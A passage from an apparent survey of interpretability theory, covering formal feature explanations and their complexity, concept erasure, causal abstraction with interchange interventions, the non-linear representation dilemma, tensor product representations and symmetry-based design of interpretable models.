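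A contrastive reason is a set of features that could change the decision if their values changed. For this applicant, the minimal contrastive reasons are {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, low debts}. Each contains at least one feature from each of the two sufficient sets. Any contrastive reason must do so, because the decision cannot change while all the features in a sufficient set stay the same.

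To find a subset-minimal set, we can start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time, keeping each feature whose removal would break the guarantee. If we try to drop the guarantor first, we get {income, low debts}, and if we try it last, we get {guarantor}. The theory doesn't determine which set to give the applicant. An applicant whose guarantor is about to withdraw would want to know about {income, low debts}.

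In large models, a strict guarantee often needs nearly all the features. Researchers therefore relax it and ask only that the prediction stay the same with probability at least δ when the other features vary. This small change makes the search much harder, because knowing more features can lower the probability. Consider a model with two features, each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, that outputs "yes" if both features are 1 or neither is. For the input (1, 1), the probability of keeping the answer "yes" is:

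| Fixed features | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| x₁ only | 1/3 |
| x₂ only | 1/3 |
| Neither | 5/9 |

With δ = 0.5, the procedure that drops one feature at a time stops immediately, because dropping either feature lowers the probability to 1/3. Dropping both would have met the threshold, so the procedure returns a set that isn't minimal. Checking every subset takes too long when there are many features.

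In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) examined how hard these problems are in general. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve, in polynomial time, a large class of problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm. Earlier work had shown that finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for decision trees, usually considered easy to interpret, and harder still for neural networks. With a probability threshold, even finding a subset-minimal set for one prediction is NP-hard for decision trees.

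Bassan and colleagues found that the problem becomes easier if we ask about the model as a whole. A global sufficient set keeps the prediction unchanged with probability at least δ on average over all inputs. This average never falls when we fix more features. In the example, it is about 0.51 with neither feature fixed, 0.56 with one, and 1 with both. Extra knowledge can mislead for one input, but it can't mislead on average. The one-at-a-time procedure therefore always ends at a subset-minimal set. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, the results for neural networks and for models that combine many decision trees are:

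| Task | For one prediction | On average over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a subset-minimal set | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Come close to the smallest set | No bounded approximation unless P = NP, even with one data point | Within a constant factor, if features are independent |

With 30 features, the procedure checks at most 465 sets instead of more than a billion.

This is a substantial gain, but for a different question from the one a rejected applicant wants answered. Finding what settled their own case remains hard. Using a fixed dataset also brings back the problem of unique values, discussed earlier for Shapley values. If savings differ in every record, savings alone count as a perfect explanation of any model. The computation is fast partly because it examines so few inputs.

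Marques-Silva points out that hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. The simplex algorithm for linear optimisation takes exponential time on some problems but almost never does in practice, and programs that solve logical formulas have improved greatly over two decades. Whether a guarantee is feasible for a particular model is therefore partly an empirical question. Bassan and colleagues cite user studies in which explanations of this type helped people predict a model's behaviour better than additive attributions did.

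### Starting from a statistical question

Scientists often train a model as a means of learning about the world. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben et al., 2024) sets out steps for deriving a method that serves this goal. The scientist first expresses the question as a quantity that depends on the distribution of the data, then shows that this quantity could be computed from the best possible predictor. The scientist next estimates the quantity by using the trained model in place of the best possible predictor and a sample in place of the distribution, and finally quantifies the uncertainty of the estimate.

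An invented example shows how much this can settle. Suppose we want to know how much better pupils who study regularly do in an exam than pupils who don't. Let x₁ be 1 for pupils who study regularly and x₂ be 1 for those who have a tutor. The quantity we want is the difference in the expected grade Y between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 0. Under squared error, the best predictor is m(x) = E[Y | x], and by the rules of probability

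E[Y | x₁] = E[m(x) | x₁].

So we should average the model's predictions over the values of x₂ that go with the given x₁. Let m = 50 + 10x₁ + 20x₂, and suppose that 80 per cent of pupils who study regularly have a tutor, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The average prediction is 50 + 10 + 16 = 76 for pupils who study regularly and 50 + 4 = 54 for the others, a difference of 22 points.

If we had asked how much regular study is associated with better grades among pupils with the same tutoring, the answer would be 10 points, which we would get by averaging over x₂ independently of x₁. This is the marginal way of handling a missing feature, and we used the conditional way for the earlier question. Supporters of Shapley values have argued for years over which to use, but here the question determines the choice. To read the 10 points as the effect of studying, we would also have to assume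 that nothing besides tutoring influences both study habits and grades.

The approach also shows that the estimate can be wrong because the trained model differs from the ideal predictor or because the sample is small. Retraining on resampled data gives an idea of both errors. The approach does not apply in the same way to an audit, because a regulator who investigates a lender's model wants to know about that model, including its mistakes, and not about an ideal predictor it approximates.

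Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, apply a similar view to explanations in general. They argue that an explanation is a statistic of a complicated function, just as a mean or a correlation is a statistic of a dataset. A statistic always measures what it is defined to measure, but it is useful only if people know which questions it can be used to answer. Statisticians teach, for example, that zero correlation does not imply independence, as the concept Z = x₁x₂ above illustrates. Bordt and co-workers complain that papers on explanation methods rarely discuss this kind of interpretation. On this view, when SHAP assigns zero to a decisive feature, the mistake lies in how people interpret the zero.

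Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, tried to find a statistic that people already know how to interpret. From research on how people explain things to each other, they drew five principles. Explanations should contrast the prediction with alternatives, cover every alternative, break down into simple parts, use quantities that are easy to understand, and include only what is most relevant. They proposed the weight of evidence, which for evidence e and rival hypotheses h and h′ is

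log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)].

If a fever is twice as likely with flu as without it, the weight of evidence for flu is log 2. By Bayes' rule, adding this to the log odds of flu before the fever was known gives the log odds afterwards. The explanation thus separates how common a disease is from how much evidence the symptoms provide for it, which people often confuse.

The principles motivate this measure more than they determine it, and the user must still choose the order in which to consider the evidence. When evidence comes in parts, the weight of each part depends on the parts before it. Suppose two symptoms always occur together, and the pair is twice as likely with flu as without it. The first symptom listed gets a weight of log 2 and the second gets zero, so reversing the list swaps their weights. This is the fixed-order rule that violates the symmetry axiom in the theory of Shapley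 values. Grouping related symptoms can reduce the problem, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend such grouping for models with many features.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues observed that most methods begin with a derivation of feature importance, and that researchers check only later, if at all, whether the results help people. They interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who used their tool on a practical task. Most answered the questions successfully, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability, a difficulty that no derivation would have predicted. Ten interviews can't show that the method is better than others.

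### Choosing methods by results

Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Orgad and colleagues (2026) would select methods by how well they perform on concrete tasks, regardless of the theory behind them. If a theory of explanation rests on a mistaken picture of how networks work, researchers can spend years refining methods based on it. Testing those methods on tasks with measurable outcomes exposes the mistake sooner and allows a fair comparison with simple alternatives, which are often good enough.

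Earlier in 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that plain linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

Concept erasure is a more awkward case for supporters of derivation, because the mathematics was correct. Quirke and Belrose derived QLEACE, which uses the smallest possible edit to give all classes the same mean and covariance. For one activation and two equally common classes with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the formula gives both classes a standard deviation of 2. It doubles the deviations from the mean in the first class and multiplies those in the second by 2/3.

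Quirke and Belrose edited image datasets in this way and trained networks on them, expecting the networks to find it harder to tell the classes apart. For two modern architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, this was true only at first. After about 16 passes through the data, the error dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on the original images, because the edit had added information about the classes. If values in both classes range from −6 to 6 before the edit, and from −12 to 12 in the first class and −4 to 4 in the second after it, a value of 10 can come only from the first class. By training networks, Quirke and Belrose learned that QLEACE could meet its stated goal perfectly and still make the classes easier to tell apart.

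The same experiments illustrate the main reply to the pragmatic view, that a good score on one task doesn't show when a method will work on another. In simple feedforward networks, QLEACE consistently slowed learning, generally by more than LEACE did. Someone who had tested only those networks would have chosen QLEACE, which was the wrong choice for the others. Belrose and colleagues report a similar problem with non-linear erasers based on kernels, which are mathematical measures of similarity. An eraser fitted with one kernel does not protect well against predictors that use another.

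Pragmatists can answer that a good evaluation should include unfamiliar data and several kinds of network. This helps, and the comparison of probes on harmful requests did include requests unlike the training examples. But testers can include only the differences they think of, and in safety work the most important cases may be ones that nobody can test in advance. A method can also score well without serving the real aim if the task is a poor stand-in for it, just as an explanation that never changes scores well when judged by low sensitivity.

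Theory helps here by showing what a result depends on. QLEACE treats each class differently, so its edits can reveal the class. Understanding this let Quirke and Belrose design a variant that applies the same edit to every image, so it cannot add information about the class, although it leaves some quadratic information in place. Like QLEACE, the variant didn't reliably make learning harder, and for convolutional networks it made learning easier than LEACE did. They concluded that the known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable.

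The conditions of a theorem can also be checked in a new setting. If developers fit LEACE to one collection of texts and apply it to another, the class means may no longer be equal, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. They can check this by computing two averages, whereas they couldn't detect it from a score on the first collection. Other conditions are much harder to check, such as Simai and colleagues' assumption that a concept is independent of everything else in the activations. When users can't verify the conditions, a proof gives them little more assurance than a benchmark does, and testing the method on the intended task is more informative.

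## Causal abstraction as a theory of a model's internals

Erasing a concept with LEACE can show whether a network relies on it, but not what the network does with it. To explain that, researchers in mechanistic interpretability propose a simple algorithm and claim that the network carries it out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for such a claim to be true. The paper points out that we already know all the low-level facts about a network, since anyone with access can read every weight and activation. We lack a shorter description that we can follow, and a way to tell a faithful description from a plausible story.

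### When an algorithm describes a network

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. Its hidden layer has two units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and its output is h₁ + h₂. The proposed algorithm computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. Both the network and the algorithm are causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, overriding its rule, and leaves the other rules unchanged.

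To compare the two models, we need an alignment. This assigns each variable of the algorithm a group of network variables and translates the group's values into values of that variable. The groups can't overlap, and the comparison ignores network variables outside them. Here S corresponds to h₁, the algorithm's inputs and outputs correspond to the network's, and h₂ belongs to no group.

The alignment determines a map τ, which translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω, which translates interventions. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention I that ω can translate,

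τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and Solve gives the values of all variables after the intervention. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have on another input. On the input 1, 2, 3, the network has h₁ = 3 and outputs 6. On 4, 5, 6, it has h₁ = 9. If we run the network on 1, 2, 3 but hold h₁ at 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Setting S to 9 in the algorithm also gives 12, so the network and the algorithm agree.

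This one agreement is weak evidence that h₁ stands for a + b, because two other hypotheses also predict 12. If h₁ stood for b + c, inserting its value from 4, 5, 6 should give 11 + 1 = 12, and if it stood for a + c, the result should be 10 + 2 = 12. The predictions match because each number in the second input is larger than the corresponding number in the first by the same amount. If the second input is 2, 4, 8 instead, the prediction is 9 for a + b, 13 for b + c and 12 for a + c. The network outputs 9, which supports a + b.

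Researchers therefore run many interchange interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion in which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = E[1(output of L after i = output of H after ω(i))],

where i is a randomly chosen interchange intervention and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If both runs use the same input, this is just ordinary accuracy.

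Suppose that every input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and someone wrongly believes that h₂ stands for b + c. Replacing h₂ with its value from a second input a′, b′, c′ makes the network output a + b + c′. If the hypothesis were true, the output would be a + b′ + c′. These agree only when b = b′, so the accuracy is 50 per cent. Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs would not have exposed the mistake, because the algorithm a + (b + c) gives the right output on all of them.

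Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that receives two pairs of shapes and checks whether the pairs either both match or both differ. One algorithm for this task compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. They chose the network's weights by hand so that this algorithm would be an exact abstraction of it, and confirmed this with a program. When they trained a network on the task instead, they could not tell from the weights whether it used the algorithm.

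### Variables spread across several units

In trained networks, a variable often has no unit of its own. Suppose the hidden units of the adding network are

h₁ = 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c and h₂ = 0.8(a + b) − 0.6c,

and the output is 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂, which still equals a + b + c. We can recover a + b as 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, and c as 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂. The table shows what happens when we run the network on 1, 2, 3 with values from 4, 5, 6:

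| What we replace | Output |
|---|---|
| h₁ | 14.4 |
| h₂ | 6.6 |
| 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, keeping 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ | 12 |

Only the last intervention gives the predicted 12. The sum a + b lies along a direction that involves both units, so we have to change coordinates before intervening and change back afterwards. Geiger and colleagues allow any change of coordinates that loses no information.

Distributed alignment search looks for these coordinates automatically. It trains an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the activations, so that the network's outputs after interchange interventions match the algorithm's predictions. On the shapes task, the search found coordinates in which the algorithm described the trained network.

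### A common language for existing methods

Geiger and colleagues use the theory to express many methods that others had developed separately. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input, is usually an interchange intervention. In concept erasure, the high-level model has an input, an output and a binary variable for whether the concept has been erased. It has no variable for the concept itself, so erasing gender, for example, can show that a network uses gender but not how.

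Causal scrubbing replaces activations with their values on other inputs, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. In the first adding network, a + b is 3 for both 1, 2, 3 and 0, 3, 8, so replacing h₁ on 1, 2, 3 with its value on 0, 3, 8 should leave the output at 6. The method also replaces activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with their values on random inputs. It uses the algorithm only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it. It therefore tests whether part of the network is sufficient for a behaviour, but not whether interventions on the network and the algorithm correspond.

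Causal abstraction treats a sparse autoencoder as an approximate change of coordinates because, in practice, it never rebuilds the activations perfectly. Researchers also need another method to match the autoencoder's features to the variables of an algorithm.

Steering adds a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour. Suppose our network has an extra unit k that is 0 for every input and is added to the output. Adding 5 to k raises every output by 5, but an interchange intervention on k can never change anything. Geiger and colleagues conclude that steering may show how to control a network without showing how it reasons.

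Causal abstraction also covers integrated gradients. If the baseline for a hidden layer is its activation vector on another input, completeness makes the attributions add up to the effect of swapping the two vectors. Geiger and colleagues note that this would be an inefficient way to compute an interchange intervention.

The common language unifies these methods without deriving them, but it does help researchers compare the evidence they provide. For example, steering a model successfully does not show that a researcher has found the variable the model normally uses.

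Exact abstraction is too strict for most trained networks, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. The user chooses how to compare the outcomes, which interventions to try and how often, and how to summarise the results. Geiger and colleagues leave these choices open because some inputs may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for safety reasons, while others matter less. Interchange intervention accuracy is one such choice, but it compares only outputs and takes an average, so a high score can hide failures on rare but important kinds of input.

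### Where the hypothesis comes from

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the high-level models in this framework as hypotheses that researchers propose about a network's computations. Causal abstraction specifies how to test a hypothesis but doesn't supply one. We can list the possible orders for adding three numbers, but nobody has a similar list of the ways a language model might write a legal argument.

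Distributed alignment search automates only part of the work. The researcher still has to propose the algorithm, choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions to reserve for each variable. If accuracy is low, any of these choices could be wrong, or the matrix could have trained badly. Barbiero and colleagues, who prefer to design interpretable models from symmetries, rate methods of this kind poorly.

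### What happens when any map is allowed

The theory also leaves open which changes of coordinates to consider. Geiger and colleagues were concerned that allowing only linear ones would exclude meaningful structure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that allowing all of them makes the test empty. They proved that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, as judged by interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

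- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network's units can be grouped in an order that matches the order of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

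Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training if we ignore rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory, but cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

To see why a perfect map might exist, suppose that one of the new coordinates holds the algorithm's variable and another holds a code for the entire input. An interchange intervention then combines a value from one input with a code from another. If no real input produces that combination, the map can translate it into any activation vector, including one that gives the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. In effect, the map stores the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce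 them. Sutter and colleagues describe their existence proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they also tried to train such maps. One task was a numerical version of the shapes problem. The network receives four vectors of four numbers each and must detect when the first two and the last two are both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. Their network had three layers of 16 units and was more than 99 per cent accurate. They compared three kinds of map, which used the original units, an orthogonal matrix, or a reversible neural network that could represent non-linear changes of coordinates.

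The accuracy for an algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer with the orthogonal matrix. A researcher might have concluded that the network no longer represented the two equalities by that layer. But the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with the non-linear map, so the conclusion would have depended on the choice of map. Non-linear maps also achieved more than 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

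One hypothesised algorithm, which copies the first vector before doing anything else, failed with all three maps, scoring about 50 per cent. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small for this case, since the hidden layers seemed to contain the first vector.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model must complete a sentence that introduces two people and says that one gave something to the other, but stops before the recipient's name. The algorithm first determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name accordingly. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. The theorem assumes that a model can do the task, which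 models with random weights can't, so the experiment goes beyond the theorem.

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

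### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and the experiments give this remedy some support, because the accuracy achieved with linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can itself learn part of the task. Linear maps could also miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly, which is why Geiger and colleagues did not require linearity.

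Sutter and colleagues tended to read the language-model results as support for linear representations, but said they could not justify this intuition formally. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to do this. Researchers who train probes faced the same problem and never settled it. Some measured how much a probe could memorise, and others reported accuracy together with complexity. In 2024, Arora and colleagues applied the memorisation control to causal abstraction.

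Another remedy is to test the map on inputs that differ from those used to train it. In the experiment with two people, the map failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data. This check is useful because a map that had found how the model represents word order should also work for new names. The check is incomplete, because the maps generalised to unseen examples of the same kind, even for random networks, so someone still has to decide how different the new examples should be.

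### Several explanations of one network

Even a strict limit on the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are either true or false. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation and test it by the field's own criteria. In every case, more than one passed. Méloux and colleagues found four kinds of ambiguity, which the invented examples in this table illustrate:

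| Ambiguity | Example |
|---|---|
| Several circuits reproduce the behaviour | Two units both compute a + b, and the output is the larger of them plus c. For positive numbers, either unit can be set to zero. |
| One circuit has several interpretations | A unit's signal is high only if both its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high means true, and "or" if high means false. |
| Several algorithms align with the network | The hidden layer copies a, b and c, and the output adds all three. Both (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) pass every test. |
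| One algorithm aligns with several places | One layer copies a, b and c, and the next computes a + b. The variable S aligns with two units in the first or one in the second. |

The third example needs no change of coordinates. We test (a + b) + c by aligning S with the copies of a and b together. Replacing both copies with those from another input gives a′ + b′ + c, which matches the algorithm's output. We test a + (b + c) in the same way, using the copies of b and c. Both algorithms score 100 per cent, but the network adds the three numbers in a single step, so it has no order of addition.

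This matters less for predicting what an intervention will do. Both algorithms are correct about interventions on their own variables, so a researcher can use either. It matters more if someone reads the algorithm as an account of what the model worked out first. For example, to show that a model decided on its answer before it considered the evidence, a researcher needs more than a perfect score for an algorithm with those steps, because another algorithm might score just as well.

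Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that would require an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. Adding criteria would rule out more candidate explanations, but each criterion needs its own justification. Simplicity, for example, reflects what people find useful rather than what the network computes.

### Axioms for validating an interpretation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms for judging whether a mechanistic interpretation is valid. These axioms apply to the finished interpretation, whereas those behind Shapley values and integrated gradients constrain the numbers that a method should produce. Researchers can use the axioms to reject an interpretation, but they still have to find the interpretation first.

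Suppose an interpretation divides a network's computation into stages and describes what each stage produces. We can validate it with two checks. First, we can translate the activations after a stage into the terms of the description and check that they match what the described algorithm would have computed. Second, we can build a full set of activations from the algorithm's values, insert them into the network, and check that its output stays the same. In the first adding network, the second check means replacing the hidden layer on 1, 2, 3 with a layer built from S = 3 and c = 3. If the real layer carried anything else that the output needed, the output would change.

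Applying such checks to each stage separately helps to locate errors in an interpretation. A check of the final output alone could miss two errors that cancel. But the matches will rarely be perfect in a trained network, so the user has to choose how many failures to tolerate and which inputs to test.

The paper's case study is a model trained on 2-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The input is a list of clauses, each containing two variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. For example, the formula

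(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)

is satisfiable, because x₀ can be true while x₁ and x₂ are false. The researchers generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas, each with ten clauses and up to five variables. They trained the model on 60 per cent of them for 1,000 passes through the data, and built a separate set of 200,000 formulas for analysing it.

This is a good test case because different algorithms give the same answers. One algorithm tries all 32 assignments of the five variables. Another treats each clause as a pair of implications, so that "x₀ or x₁" becomes "if not x₀, then x₁" and "if not x₁, then x₀". The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable implies its own negation and the negation implies the variable. A model that had learned either algorithm perfectly would give the same outputs, so only examining the intermediate stages could favour one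 interpretation over the other.

### One structure behind four methods

Causal abstraction makes no assumption about how a network stores information, which is why Sutter and colleagues could construct maps that fit anything. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start with a specific assumption. They propose that activations are approximately tensor product representations, which combine contents, called fillers, with positions, called roles. The formula is

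h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ,

where fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The operation ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, giving a table of numbers.

Let the vector for "actor" be (1, 0) and for "chef" (0, 1), and let the role of subject be (1, 0) and that of object (1, 1). If we leave out the verb, "the actor sees the chef" becomes a table with the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and "the chef sees the actor" becomes one with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Adding only the two word vectors would give (1, 1) for both sentences and lose the difference.

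We recover the subject by taking the dot product of each row with (1, −1). This vector's dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, so it removes the object. The first sentence gives (1, 0), which is "actor", and the second gives (0, 1), which is "chef".

Zhang and McCoy trained an encoder that builds such a table, flattens it into a vector, and applies a matrix W and a constant b to imitate the activations of a trained network. They specified the fillers and roles by hand. When they replaced the real activations with the encoder's imitations in small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols, the networks still gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time on average. On sentences with a fixed form, such as one in which an actor will see a chef, the encoder accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the activations of models designed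 to represent sentences, and more than 60 per cent in three general language models.

They then used the encoder to construct four kinds of analysis that researchers normally carry out separately:

| Method | Why it works if the assumption holds | Result of building it from the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies by adding and subtracting activations | Changing one filler from f to f′ always adds W·vec((f′ − f)rᵀ), whatever the other fillers are | As accurate as ordinary analogies, or more so |
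| Linear probes | A linear operation can undo W and recover the filler of a chosen role | Largely matched trained probes, including at positions where those did badly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Each feature can detect one filler in one role | Accounted for 96 per cent of the variation on average, usually a little less than trained versions |
| Activation patching | Swapping the subject changes the activations by the difference between two filler-role pairs | Correlated at more than 0.999 with ordinary patching in three language models |

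This comes closer to a derivation than most unifications do. Its premise is a factual claim that experiments can test, and once the encoder is fitted, the weights of each probe follow by algebra. It explains why the four methods work on these networks, but not which of them a researcher should use. In the table, the constructed features score higher than those of ordinary autoencoders in all six models. This is to be expected, because Zhang and McCoy scored features by how well they detected particular words in particular roles, which is exactly what the constructed features are designed to do.

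The assumption also leads to new predictions. Ordinary patching runs the model on two sentences and copies an activation from one run to the other. If the assumption is right, one run should be enough, because the encoder can calculate how changing the subject would change the activation. Zhang and McCoy tested this on prompts that state who saw whom and then ask the model to complete a passive version of the sentence. The calculated activations had nearly the same effect as the copied ones across all layers and positions.

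A simpler theory would have predicted this too. Suppose a network has a separate vector for every word in every role, with no connection between "chef" as subject and "chef" as object, and adds the vectors for the words in a sentence. Changing the subject would still add a fixed difference, so analogies and patching would work the same way. Probes could read the words if the vectors were distinct enough, and an autoencoder could have one feature for each vector. Most of the evidence in the table therefore supports addition, which the two theories share, rather than the tensor product.

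In the tensor product theory, unlike the simpler one, a network can reuse its representation of a word in different roles. Zhang and McCoy's sentences used five verbs and 77 nouns that could each be subject or object. The simpler theory needs 159 unrelated vectors, while the tensor product needs 82 fillers and three roles. Only the tensor product predicts how a network will represent "chef" as an object from examples in which "chef" is always the subject. In an experiment they call exploratory, Zhang and McCoy left some combinations of filler and role out of the encoder's training data, and they report that the encoder generalised to them. The success of the constructed probes also supports the tensor product, because the probes for different roles share one set of fillers.

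So far the evidence comes from short sequences and sentences whose structure the researchers knew in advance. For ordinary text, researchers would first have to choose the roles, and a wrong choice could make the encoder fail even if the network did use tensor products. Zhang and McCoy point to earlier work on learning the roles automatically. Researchers would then not have to choose them, but the encoder would have more freedom to fit. Sutter and colleagues' results are a reason to compare any such encoder with one fitted to an untrained network.

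## The Standard Interpretable Model and design from symmetries

In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (released in June 2026 and since revised), Barbiero and colleagues start from what a user can understand and try to deduce how to build a model for that user. Causal abstraction works in the opposite direction, starting from a trained network and looking for a description that fits it. The paper's name echoes the Standard Model of particle physics, which physicists built on symmetries, transformations that leave something unchanged. An interpretability symmetry is a transformation that must leave some property of a model unchanged for the model to count as interpretable. It is unrelated to the symmetry axiom for Shapley values.

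They claim that their theory derives interpretable methods from first principles, and that it removes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### From one definition to four symmetries

The idea took shape over about a year. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, complained that existing definitions of interpretability gave no guidance on how to design a model. They called a model m interpretable to a user h if the user, reasoning in familiar terms, reaches the same results. If τ translates the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms, the requirement is

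τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Suppose a model sorts pictures of the digits 0 and 1 using two bits, one for "is a one" and the other for "is red". Given (0, 0), it outputs 1, which the translation τ maps to "even". A user who first translates the input as "not a one, not red" also concludes that the digit is even. This agreement is called inference equivariance.

Checking it for every input is infeasible. A picture of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. The paper puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is actually nearer 10⁸⁰, but 10³⁰ is still far too many to check. The paper proposes checking concepts instead of pixels. If the output depends on only five yes-or-no concepts, 32 combinations cover every picture. A theorem gives conditions under which this shortcut works. One is that the translation is sound, so that "round"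 refers to the same objects for the model as for the user. Most of the work lies in confirming this condition, because someone has to compare the model's use of "round" with the user's across the same 10³⁰ possible pictures.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, a position paper from January, kept inference equivariance and added three more requirements:

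- Information invariance: a compressed version Z of the input X keeps everything that matters for the output Y. Formally, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, meaning that X adds no information about Y once we know Z.
- Concept-closure invariance: each word refers to the same objects for the model and the user.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class of functions that the user can reason about.

Structural invariance depends heavily on the user. For example, a model might tend to output 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. A student who thinks only in weighted sums can't reproduce this behavior. A researcher who also uses the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can, because x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 in exactly those cases. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

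In January the researchers hypothesised that these four symmetries suffice. By June they had dropped one, inference equivariance, which was the original definition, and left user studies to test whether people can predict a model's behaviour. They had also loosened concept closure, so that it required agreement about which of two objects has more of a quality rather than identical sets of objects. These revisions are sensible, but they also show that the list reflects the researchers' judgement about what matters.

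### A user with a vocabulary and limited time

The user in the June theory has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of scoring how well each one applies to an object, and limited capacity for computation. Such a user might judge an object 0.9 round and 0.3 small, and multiply the two to get 0.27 for "small and round". Barbiero and colleagues adopt three premises about what this user needs:

- Alignment: the model and the user mean the same thing by each concept.
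- Dependence: once the concepts are fixed, so is the output.
- Tractability: the model combines concepts only in ways that the user can work through.

They turn each premise into a symmetry, and each symmetry into a constraint, a quantity that is zero when the symmetry holds. A developer can then add the constraints to the training loss and minimise

L + λ₁C₁ + λ₂C₂ + λ₃C₃,

where L is the prediction error, the C terms measure violations of the three symmetries, and the λ weights set the penalties. This works with any network, but it only encourages the symmetries, and only around the training examples. The alternative is an architecture that can't violate the constraints.

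This procedure is not specific to interpretability. The paper's warm-up example assumes that the order of the inputs should not matter. The symmetry is f(z) = f(π(z)) for every reordering π, the constraint is the difference between the two sides, and a suitable architecture is f₂(Σ f₁(zᵢ)), since a sum does not depend on order. The deduction is correct, but the resulting network can be as opaque as any other. Anything the theory contributes to interpretability must therefore come from the three premises and from how well the mathematics captures them.

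### Concepts that change in the same direction

Concept scores have arbitrary units, so the theory looks only at how they change. Let c_h be the user's score for a concept such as size, and c the model's. Let g be a transformation that raises the user's score for every object z, such as enlarging it. The alignment symmetry requires

c(g·z) = ρ(c(z)), with ρ(s) > s for every score s.

If each transformation has its own single function ρ, this condition is too strict. Suppose g makes apples 1 cm wider and pears 2 cm wider. An apple and a pear of the same size then end up different sizes, so the new size is not a function of the old one. The user's own concept of size would fail the test. The constraint keeps only the direction of change, which is presumably what was intended:

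C₁ = 1[Δc_h > 0] · γ(Δc).

Here Δc_h and Δc are the changes in the two scores. The bracket is 1 if the user's score rises and 0 otherwise. γ is zero if the model's score rises and positive if it doesn't. In practice, any two objects that the user ranks differently can serve as an object and its transformed version.

To build alignment into the architecture, Barbiero and colleagues use a linear concept map, c(z) = θ·z. For every pair that the user ranks, they subtract the lower object's vector from the higher one's and put the difference in a row of a matrix D. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, then gives

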